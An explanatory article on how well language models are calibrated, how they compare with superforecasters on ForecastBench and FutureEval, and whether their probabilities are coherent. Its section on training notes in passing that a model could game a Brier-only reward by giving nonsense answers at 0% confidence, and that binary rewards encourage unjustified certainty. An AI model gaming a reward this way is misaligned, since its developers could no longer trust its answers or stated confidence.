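Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it can't answer correctly. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, the setting with the most reasoning. In November, it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort. It lists much lower rates for Google's models, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%, both at high effort.

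These rates don't measure calibration, because the test doesn't collect probabilities. Two perfectly calibrated models can have very different rates if one answers only when it is more likely to be right. Suppose both have a 90% chance of being right on the same 50 questions and a 30% chance on another 50, and would give exactly those probabilities if asked. One model answers everything and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, so its hallucination rate is 100%. The other answers only the first 50, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and declines the rest, so its rate is 5/55, or 9%.

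*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses two extreme cases to show that calibration error doesn't measure how often a model hallucinates. A model that always answers wrongly and states 0% confidence has zero calibration error, even though it hallucinates every time. If a model states 0% confidence but is always right, its calibration error is 100%, although it never hallucinates.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by hardly answering anything. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier 2026 version of the rankings from Artificial Analysis. For this reason the benchmark also has a net score, which rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals, so a guess is worthwhile if it is more likely to be right than wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54 at the start of November 2026, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 48. Together with the hallucination rates,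 those scores imply that out of 100 questions, Opus 5.5 got about 65 right and 17 wrong, and Carbon about 59 right and 5 wrong. Opus 5.5 seems to know more, but a user who can't check the answers may well prefer Carbon.

When the benchmark launched in 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The leading models now give right answers much more often than wrong ones, even though Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that became too easy.

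### Questions about the future

A model may have seen the answers to exam questions during training, but it can't have memorized events that hadn't happened yet. Nel's KalshiBench therefore uses 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi that were settled in October and November 2025, after the training data of all five tested models ended. The questions cover sports, politics, entertainment and other subjects, and 40% resolved "yes". Nel prompted the models to be calibrated, answer yes or no, and then give the probability of "yes".

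Claude Opus 4.5 did best. Its expected calibration error was 0.120, or 12 points, and its Brier score was 0.227. Always forecasting the base rate of 40% would have scored about 0.241, and none of the other four models beat that. From Nel's data, Opus 4.5's Brier score breaks down roughly as follows:

0.241 (uncertainty) + 0.020 (reliability) − 0.034 (resolution) = 0.227

Perfect calibration would have lowered the score only to about 0.207. The larger problem was low resolution, meaning that Opus 4.5 couldn't distinguish very well between events that would happen and events that wouldn't. Part of its calibration error is noise, because with 300 questions spread over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster making the same forecasts would typically show an error of about 6 points by chance.

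GPT-5.2, run with extended reasoning, came last with an error of 39.5 points, and Nel concludes that more reasoning makes calibration worse. But on many questions the model seems to have given its confidence in its own answer instead of the probability of "yes". It gave a probability above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions. If it had answered "yes" to all of those, it would have been right about 40% of the time, but it was right 65% of the time. So it must often have answered "no" and still given a high number. The scoring would count a correct "no" with 95% confidence as a 95% forecast of "yes". The figures for DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen show a milder version of the same mismatch, while Opus 4.5 mostly followed the instructions.

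Comparing each model's average confidence in its answers with its accuracy avoids most of this problem:

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference | Published calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 points | 12.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 points | 28.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 points | 29.8 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 points | 39.5 points |
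| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 points | 29.7 points |

All five models were still overconfident, and when GPT-5.2 was more than 90% confident, it was wrong 28% of the time. But GPT-5.2 no longer stands out as the worst, so KalshiBench is only weak evidence that reasoning damages calibration. It does show that a model's calibration score can depend heavily on whether the model correctly interpreted which number to give.

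### What training does to calibration

The evidence is better on the effect of reinforcement learning, the main method for training models to reason. In the usual version for math and code, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. The reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model isn't penalized for wild guesses or unjustified certainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of training hurts calibration. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes models becoming far too confident in wrong answers.

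Rewarding only a good Brier score would backfire, because a model could earn a perfect one by giving a nonsense answer to every question and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward instead:

Reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is smallest when q = p, where it equals p × (1 − p). The expected reward is then p − p × (1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating p as its confidence.

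Damani and colleagues prove that other rewards of this form also work if they use a bounded proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if honest probabilities get the best expected score, and bounded if there is a limit to how bad a score can be. The logarithmic score is proper but unbounded. If it replaced the Brier penalty, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success would get an expected reward of about −0.31, while deliberate nonsense with 0% confidence would get 0. In their experiments, training with the Brier penalty improved both calibration and accuracy.

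Ma and colleagues are less optimistic about combining the two goals. They find that the adjustments that increase accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error, so they train reasoning and confidence separately. On math and coding tests, their method matched the accuracy of GRPO, a standard training algorithm, and had the best calibration of the methods they compared. Both papers could be right, because the best possible model under a combined reward could be both accurate and calibrated even if the two goals conflict during individual training steps.

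Developers can influence whether a model is overconfident or underconfident through the rewards they use in training. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes some reward schemes that favor overconfidence and others that favor underconfidence, and in its experiments models tended to lean in the direction the rewards favored. A new model's calibration may therefore depend as much on what its developer rewarded as on how capable it is.

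### Does calibration improve with capability?

More accurate models are better calibrated on average, but the relationship is loose and partly follows from how calibration error is calculated. On Scale's leaderboard, models with less than 10% accuracy have calibration errors between 69 and 89 points, while those above 30% have errors between 20 and 57. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the second-place model have errors of 51 and 20 points, despite almost the same accuracy. Such a wide gap suggests that capability does not largely determine calibration.

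The ability to tell success from failure is probably more important than calibration, because rescaling a model's probabilities afterward can't add it. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to complete. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models did improve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed. Nel cites a more encouraging 2022 study in which larger models were better calibrated on factual questions. The results may differ because it is easier for a model to judge whether it knows a fact than whether it can finish a long task.

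It is hard to say how far models are from human experts. The US Weather Bureau's rain forecasts in the 1960s were off by 3 to 5 points on average, compared with 12 points for Claude Opus 4.5 on Kalshi questions. But weather forecasters predict the same kind of event every day and soon find out whether they were right, while the Kalshi questions ranged from elections to cryptocurrency prices.

*GRACE* (2025) tries to make the comparison fairer by testing models on quiz questions that people have also answered, with clues that arrive one at a time. The score gives more weight to confidence when few people have found the answer, so a model gains most by being right early and loses most by being confidently wrong early. But the score rises or falls in direct proportion to confidence, so it doesn't reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. A model with a 60% chance of being right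 would maximize its expected score by reporting 100% confidence.

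## Have models caught up with the best human forecasters?

The best AI systems are now roughly as accurate as panels of top human forecasters on short-term questions about world events. The evidence comes mainly from two ongoing comparisons, ForecastBench and FutureEval. In both, the remaining gap is too small to distinguish from luck, so neither shows AI clearly ahead. Both measure accuracy, not just calibration.

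### How ForecastBench works

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, releases 500 questions every two weeks, all with answers that are unknown when the forecasts are due. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe the current design in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a post from October 2025. Half of the questions are market questions, which the institute takes from the forecasting platforms Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The rest are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as conflict counts, economic statistics, share prices and Wikipedia. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later.

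The human scores date from July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for nine days and gave each of them 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through, the participants could read one another's forecasts and discuss them. An average of eight people answered each question. The panel's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the median of a public sample. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 with access to market prices, and the best model without them scored 0.136.

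AI systems entered in 2026 answer different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered, so plain Brier scores would favor whoever got the easier set. The institute therefore adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due:

Adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

Suppose the market gives an event a 90% chance and the event happens. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, worse than the market. If the market had given it a 50% chance, a forecaster who said 60% would score 0.16 − 0.25 = −0.09, much better than the market.

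Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model that splits each score into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. It compares newer models with the superforecasters indirectly, using models that took part in several rounds. If an old model was 0.03 worse than the superforecasters in 2024, and a new one is 0.04 better than the old one on later questions, the new one is estimated to be 0.01 better than the superforecasters. Errors can build up over successive comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in October 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters. Its adjusted score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (the institute adds a constant to keep these scores on the usual Brier scale). By then the public's median forecast had dropped from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd.

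### The July 2026 result

In early July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander published *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten. The institute responded two weeks later with *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which made the weaker claim that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of these systems came from Cassi AI. Its one-sided p-value on the overall score was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

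Cassi's system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information, and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and gives a final probability. This was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like skill because many of them are about one-off events. On dataset questions, where looking up a lot of data quickly helps, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

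Cassi's system had a tiny lead over the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated in August that Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 in Brier score and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017. The 95% intervals, 0.006 to 0.040 for Cassi and 0.002 to 0.035 for the superforecasters, overlap almost completely. The institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

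The published scores can make the change look bigger than it was. Since March 2026, the leaderboard has used the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Always saying 50% earns 50 points, and perfect foresight earns 100. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, Cassi's system led them by 76.6 to 75.6. The superforecasters' score fell even though it was based on the same forecasts from 2024. Dominus traced the drop to the constant that the institute adds to adjusted scores, which rose as harder questions entered the pool and lowered everyone's index.

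### A two-year-old human score

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the dispute. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast*, is that the institute compares steadily improving machines with a single human effort from 2024. It argues that superforecasters do their best work in teams that keep discussing and updating their forecasts, while the 2024 panel worked largely alone. The objection is reasonable, but it undersells the panel, which did have a group stage and was scored on the median of several people's forecasts.

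A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 results made the opposite complaint, that it seemed unfair to compare one model with the median of a crowd, which is harder to beat than one person. That was a fair criticism of the comparison with GPT-4.5, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which also pools several forecasts.

Superforecasters might not do better today, apart from having better tools. If a new panel used AI for research, it would be hard to tell how much of its score was human. The larger problem with an old score is statistical, because the chain of comparisons linking it to new models gets longer every month. Using market questions avoids the chain but requires assuming that beating the market was about equally hard in 2024 and 2026.

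The institute planned a fresh superforecaster round for fall 2026. By early December it had not published any results from it.

AI developers also get many more attempts. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested more than 500 AI entries, many of them versions of the same systems, but only one entry from the superforecasters. If ten systems were all exactly as good as the superforecasters, luck alone would decide the order, and at least one system would rank above the superforecasters ten times out of eleven. A first-place finish by the best of many entries is therefore weak evidence that AI is better than the superforecasters. It is better evidence that AI is close to their level, since poor systems would rarely rank first by luck.

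### Beating the market price

Entrants on the main leaderboard see a market price with each market question, and some models seem to have simply repeated it. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions, it gave exactly the market price. Good Judgment complained that the July announcement did not address this and said the leading systems might just be combining market prices.

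But copying the market price can't explain a score better than the market's. A system that submitted the market price on the due date would get an adjusted score of exactly zero, and Cassi's system did better. It might still have used prices from other markets, for example by correcting a price on a thinly traded site with one from a busier site. That would be a useful skill, but it would depend on people or other machines having already made good forecasts elsewhere.

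Dominus tested whether anyone on ForecastBench reliably beats the market. Of 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. When tested separately, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the market. Dominus argues that testing them separately is justified because other people had already singled them out. This argument is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute singled it out for scoring well, presumably on many of the same questions.

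Dominus describes the benchmark to beat as the price forecasters were shown, but these tests use a newer one. The prompts contain market prices from ten days before the due date, while the scoring uses prices from the due date. Over 3,175 questions, the newer prices had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older ones 0.0843 (lower is better), so a forecaster that simply copied the price in its prompt would appear slightly worse than the market. On the public leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries did no better than the older prices. The other 69 did better, though some of them may have been lucky.

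The institute gives its baseline models the same questions with and without the market price, which shows how much the price helps. Without it, the median score was 51.5 on the Brier Index, barely better than always saying 50%. With it, the median was 68.1, but repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' adjustments typically made the price less accurate. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right".

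Good Judgment cites outside evidence from the Financial Times, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI matched the market, and its written reasoning relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 meeting, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but moving from 92% to 100% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064. The Fed also decides on rates only about eight times a year, so this test is weak evidence about forecasting in general.

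### Bots against professionals

FutureEval, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids several of these problems because bots and people answer the same questions at about the same time. The people are a team of ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their track records and clear explanations of their reasoning. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* describes the January to April 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions and the professionals answered 99 of them. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots had the last hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

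Metaculus picks the ten best bots using only questions that the professionals did *not* answer. A bot that makes the team by luck therefore has no advantage in the contest itself. Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts, taking the median on yes-or-no questions. If the event happens, the score is:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability)

If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities the teams gave to "no". Suppose the bots give the event a 60% chance and the professionals give it 66%. The bots lose 9.5 points if it happens and gain 16.3 if it doesn't. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did (for example, 41% instead of 50%).

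Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest score on December 1:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935. It is wider than the spring one, so the summer result is consistent with a human lead of more than six points or an AI lead of about the same size. The change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). The big improvement came between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. There were no comparisons between those dates, so the series doesn't show whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

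In its July reply, Good Judgment could still point out that professionals had won every FutureEval contest "by a large margin". The spring results, published in September, made that claim out of date. Professionals have finished ahead in all six contests, but the margin was negligible in the last two.

Professionals do better in the individual rankings. They took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. Some of their advantage comes from answering every question, because Metaculus ranks individuals by total score. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question, which would have put it fifth, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th. Its average is very uncertain, with an interval from 11 to 35. Comparing so many individuals makes lucky and unlucky placings more likely, so Metaculus puts more weight on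 the team result.

Combining forecasts helps the bots up to a point. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, because taking the median can't make up for a majority of weak forecasters.

The spring scores also varied by type of question. The bot team was behind by 2.5 points on yes-or-no questions and by 5 on multiple-choice questions, but 3.5 ahead on numeric ones, such as the average price of gasoline in April. There were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numeric ones, so these differences may not hold over a larger set.

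### Models and the systems built around them

In most of the systems at the top of these rankings, a developer has added software, often called scaffolding, to one or more general models. The software searches for news, runs several forecasts and combines them. Whether "AI" has caught up therefore depends on whether "AI" means these systems or a model with a simple prompt.

Metaculus runs its own simple bots for comparison. Each searches the internet, gives a model a prompt of about 30 lines, makes five forecasts and combines them. One bot, based on OpenAI's o1, won the bot tournament in the first quarter of 2025. Another, based on o3, came second out of 96 in the next quarter. The best simple bot placed 14th out of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

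Metaculus concludes that scaffolding has become more valuable. That is probably right, but newer models may account for part of the change. The simple bots had to keep the same model all season, and the best one used GPT-5.1. Developers of the other bots could upgrade, and nine of the ten highest-ranked developers who answered a survey were using GPT-5.4. A fairer test would give the simple bots the same model as their competitors.

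More reasoning also helped. Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. If the settings were equally good, that would happen by chance only once in 256 tries, but this assumes the comparisons were independent, and they all used the same questions.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind the specialized systems. Cost doesn't seem to be a great barrier to building such a system, since hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring. Someone who asks a chatbot for a probability will probably still get a worse forecast than these headline results suggest, especially if the chatbot doesn't search for recent news.

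### The Metaculus Cup

Bots have also competed in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament for people. In summer 2025, a bot from the company Mantic became the first to make the top ten, placing eighth out of 549. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025) quotes a press report in which Wilson, a Metaculus engineer, urged caution because the contest had only 60 questions and most contestants were amateurs.

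Bots have since done much better. In the spring 2026 Cup, a system from the company Preseen came third. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. The superforecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports these results in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) and compares them to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he had written that models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

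De Neufville attributes the change largely to how much research an AI system can do. In half an hour, it can do work that would take a person a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travel plans for another. De Neufville had thought human judgment would be hard to replace, but now suspects people often use judgment because they don't have time for a proper analysis.

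An open tournament also rewards sustained effort. A bot can answer every question and revise its forecasts every day, which few people with jobs would do. This is useful to anyone who needs forecasts, but it means that a high rank in the Cup doesn't show how a bot would compare with an expert who had put in the same effort.

### Conditional forecasts

Nearly all of these results are about whether something will happen. People making decisions often need a conditional forecast instead, the probability of one event if another one happens. It follows from two ordinary probabilities:

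P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

If there is a 30% chance that a central bank cuts rates in March, and a 12% chance that it cuts rates and a recession follows, the chance of a recession given a cut is 0.12 / 0.30, or 40%.

Early models were bad at forecasting combinations of events. In the 2024 version of ForecastBench, half of the models' questions were about pairs of events. Including these questions widened the gap between superforecasters and the best model from 0.026 to 0.054 in Brier score. The superforecasters had not answered the paired questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate forecasts as if the events were independent, which probably understates how well they would have done. The models' poor scores are more striking because they could have multiplied their own forecasts in the same way.

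The institute later tested conditional forecasts directly, around late 2025. According to Alexander, who spoke to people there in November 2026, models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand what a conditional question was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, but wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute expects better measurements in a few months. For now, the evidence of parity applies only to ordinary questions.

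Conditional forecasts are also slow to test. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, it takes about 1,000 questions to get 100 that anyone can score.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell a decision-maker what would happen if they acted. The chance of recession could be 40% after a rate cut and 15% without one because central banks tend to cut rates when the economy already looks weak. To isolate the effect of the cut, a forecaster would have to compare cases in which everything else was the same. With ten other yes-or-no factors, there are 1,024 combinations. No human panel would answer that many questions, but an AI system could. At least one company already does something similar, though Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

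To get around the lack of real-world answers, the institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game modeled on *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and play it out many times to see what that decision causes. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a paper on forecasting simulated worlds, seems to be part of this work. The game is easier to predict than the real world, so scores won't carry over. But if accuracy falls by a similar amount between ordinary, conditional and causal questions in both settings, researchers could use the game to estimate that drop for real-world forecasts.

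## Do models' probabilities obey the rules of logic and probability?

Models often give inconsistent probabilities, at least when asked related questions in separate chats. The errors range from tiny to severe depending on the model, and an irrelevant remark in the prompt can make them several times larger. Within a single chat, recent models are mostly consistent.

### De Finetti's theorem as a score

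De Finetti's theorem links Dutch books to the probability axioms. Suppose an agent gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to events E₁ to Eₙ. The events divide the future into atoms, the finest outcomes they can distinguish. For example, two logically unrelated events create four atoms: both happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. De Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists if and only if the atoms can be given non-negative probabilities that add up to 1, such that each pᵢ is the sum of the probabilities of the atoms in which Eᵢ happens.

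If such atom probabilities exist, every bet at the agent's prices has an expected profit of zero under them. So does every combination of bets, which means no combination can make money in every atom. The proof of the converse uses the fact that the coherent sets of probabilities form a convex region. A flat surface can therefore separate this region from any incoherent set, and the direction perpendicular to that surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

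Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the theorem to score models:

Arbitrage profit = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ × (Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here bᵢ is the stake on event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in atom j and 0 if it doesn't. The minimum is the bettor's profit in the worst atom, and the maximum is over all ways of dividing one unit of stakes. Because every part of the problem is linear, it can be solved exactly by linear programming, a standard optimization method.

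In one example, a model forecast a stock's return on the next day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two parts add up to only 0.7833. At these probabilities, a bettor can buy a third of a unit on each part, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a third of a unit on the whole for 0.2722. If the return lands between −1 and 1, the bettor collects a third of a unit on one part and owes the same on the whole. Otherwise, nobody owes anything. Either way, the bettor keeps about 0.011 per unit staked.

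The arbitrage profit also equals the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent. Raising both parts by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 makes them add up, and no set of smaller changes would. If a model scores 0.20, at least one of its answers has to move by at least 20 percentage points. For an event and its opposite, the profit is half the difference between the sum of the two probabilities and 100%. The agent who gave a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 55% chance of not passing would score 0.075.

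The score depends on which questions the tester asks, and adding questions can only raise it or leave it unchanged. No one can check everything a model might be asked. Thirty yes-or-no claims can produce more than a billion combinations of true and false (atoms), and no known checking method is fast for every large set of linked claims.

### Early checks, one rule at a time

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) ran ten checks on forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Software generated logically related questions from forecasting-platform questions and news articles, and the forecasters answered each question separately. An error counted as a failure only if it was at least as serious as giving 50% and 60% to opposite outcomes. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the better reasoning models, failed the negation check,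 which tests whether the probabilities of opposite outcomes add up to 100%, on 58% of the platform questions and 52% of the news questions.

They measured violations by the profit a trader could make from an automated market that adjusts its prices by a logarithmic rule. If a model gives p to an event and q to its negation, the violation is:

Violation = −2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

For 50% and 60%, this comes to 0.010. For 89% and 1%, it is 0.057, almost six times as much, although both pairs add up to ten points away from 100% and Andrews and Sarkar's formula would give them the same arbitrage profit. The logarithmic version penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, which makes sense if the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk matters more than one between 50% and 60%. Profits from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

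Some checks were much better than others at identifying accurate forecasters. Violations of the rule P(A) × P(B | A) = P(A and B) had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score on platform questions and 0.71 on news questions. For violations of the negation rule, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. A likely reason is that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass the negation check by answering 50% every time, but would fail the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5.

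### Fifteen models and 14 events

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 stock-days, each a stock on a particular date between August and December 2025. The models saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not its name. The next day's return could fall in one of four ranges: below −1 standard deviation, between −1 and 0, between 0 and 1, or above 1. These ranges can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. The models forecast each event in a fresh session, without seeing their other answers.

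GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.0021. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six of them. Rounding can't explain profits this large, because the models answered to four decimal places, which could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, had an average profit of 0.199, so its answers typically needed a correction of about 20 percentage points.

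The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. If returns followed a normal distribution, a forecaster who used that distribution every day and ignored the recent data would expect to score about 0.205. Next-day returns are so hard to predict that a model could hardly do much better than that, but this difficulty didn't limit how incoherent its probabilities could be.

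More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation is automatic, because incoherence itself adds to the Brier score. Some models may also have memorized the actual returns during training, which would make them look both more accurate and more coherent. The correlation may not hold for questions that require knowledge of politics or medicine, because the best forecast here was close to a simple base rate.

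### Why an older open model came first

The 14 models that GPT-OSS-120B beat include much newer and more capable ones, such as Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The example above may help explain how it beat them. The example is probably from GPT-OSS-120B, which Andrews and Sarkar used for most of their experiments. Its three probabilities, 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60. The prompt showed 60 past returns, so the model seems to have counted how many fell in each range and miscounted by two.

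A model that bases its probabilities on counts will be coherent if it counts correctly. If 24 returns fall in one range and 23 in the next, then 47 fall in the two together, so the model's answers will match even in separate chats. A more sophisticated forecaster might start from the counts and then adjust for recent volatility or a trend. That could be sensible, but if a model adjusts separately for each question, the adjustments may not match. This explanation is a guess about the newer models, but an experiment on GPT-OSS-120B supports it. The model became much *less* coherent when instructed to count the returns, start from those proportions and then apply its judgment.

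The reasoning settings may also matter. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default, which can mean very different amounts of reasoning for different models, and the newer models might have done better with more. The ranking shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily more coherent as people ordinarily use it, so predicting coherence from general measures of progress is risky. It doesn't show that the newer models understand probability less well than GPT-OSS-120B, and all of them could surely explain why the parts must add up to the whole.

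### How the prompt changes the result

Andrews and Sarkar also varied the prompt for GPT-OSS-120B while keeping the 14 events the same.

| Change | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Showing how many past returns fell in each range | Lower |
| Telling the model to count, then apply judgment | Much higher |
| Naming the company | Slightly higher |
| Naming the company and adding a news headline | Much higher |
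| Asking about an event and its complement together | Lower |
| Asking about two loosely related events together | Higher |
| Asking about all 14 events together | Almost zero |
| Adding an irrelevant remark | Usually higher, by up to about ten times |

The irrelevant remarks included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and one saying that the user's phone battery was at 70%. In one of the most damaging, the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but reported a gut feeling of around 70%. The same remark accompanied all 14 questions, and 70% can't be right for all of them. If a model moved every answer even 5% of the way toward 70%, its probabilities for the four ranges would add up to 109%. A bettor who sold a quarter of a unit on each range would be sure to make 0.0225, about ten times GPT-OSS-120B's usual figure.

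Averaging several answers to each question hardly reduced GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Most of the incoherence was therefore systematic.

The profit also grew when the questions had more logical connections. In one comparison, the model forecast sets of eight events covering two days, and only some sets included all the pieces of a larger event. The average profit was 0.0021 higher on those sets. Questions about the distant future were harder too. When the model had to forecast a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, profits averaged 0.007 to 0.008.

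The way a tester obtains a model's probabilities can affect their coherence more than anything in the prompt. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 480 pairs of questions. One question in each pair asked whether a label applied to a text and the other asked whether it didn't, so the two probabilities should sum to 100%. When the researchers used token probabilities for "yes" and "no", the sums were off by an average of 29 percentage points and were usually too low. When they asked the model to write its probabilities, the sums were off by an average of 12 points and tended to be too high. It is hard to say which result measures the model's own incoherence, especially since the researchers had switched off its reasoning mode.

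They compared it with Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's pairs were off by only 6.4 points on average, and random variation between identical requests would account for about 1.3 of those points. But when three labels were possible and exactly one applied, Jev's separate probabilities for them added up to 114% on average, a problem that a test limited to negation would mostly have missed.

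### Separate chats and single chats

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on questions about world events, mostly adapted from ForecastBench. They ran ten scenarios for each of three rules: the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. The table shows some of the violations they found across separate chats, with the arbitrage profit calculated for each pair.

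| Model | First question | Second question | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election: 50% | Someone who is not a Democrat wins: 55% | 0.025 |
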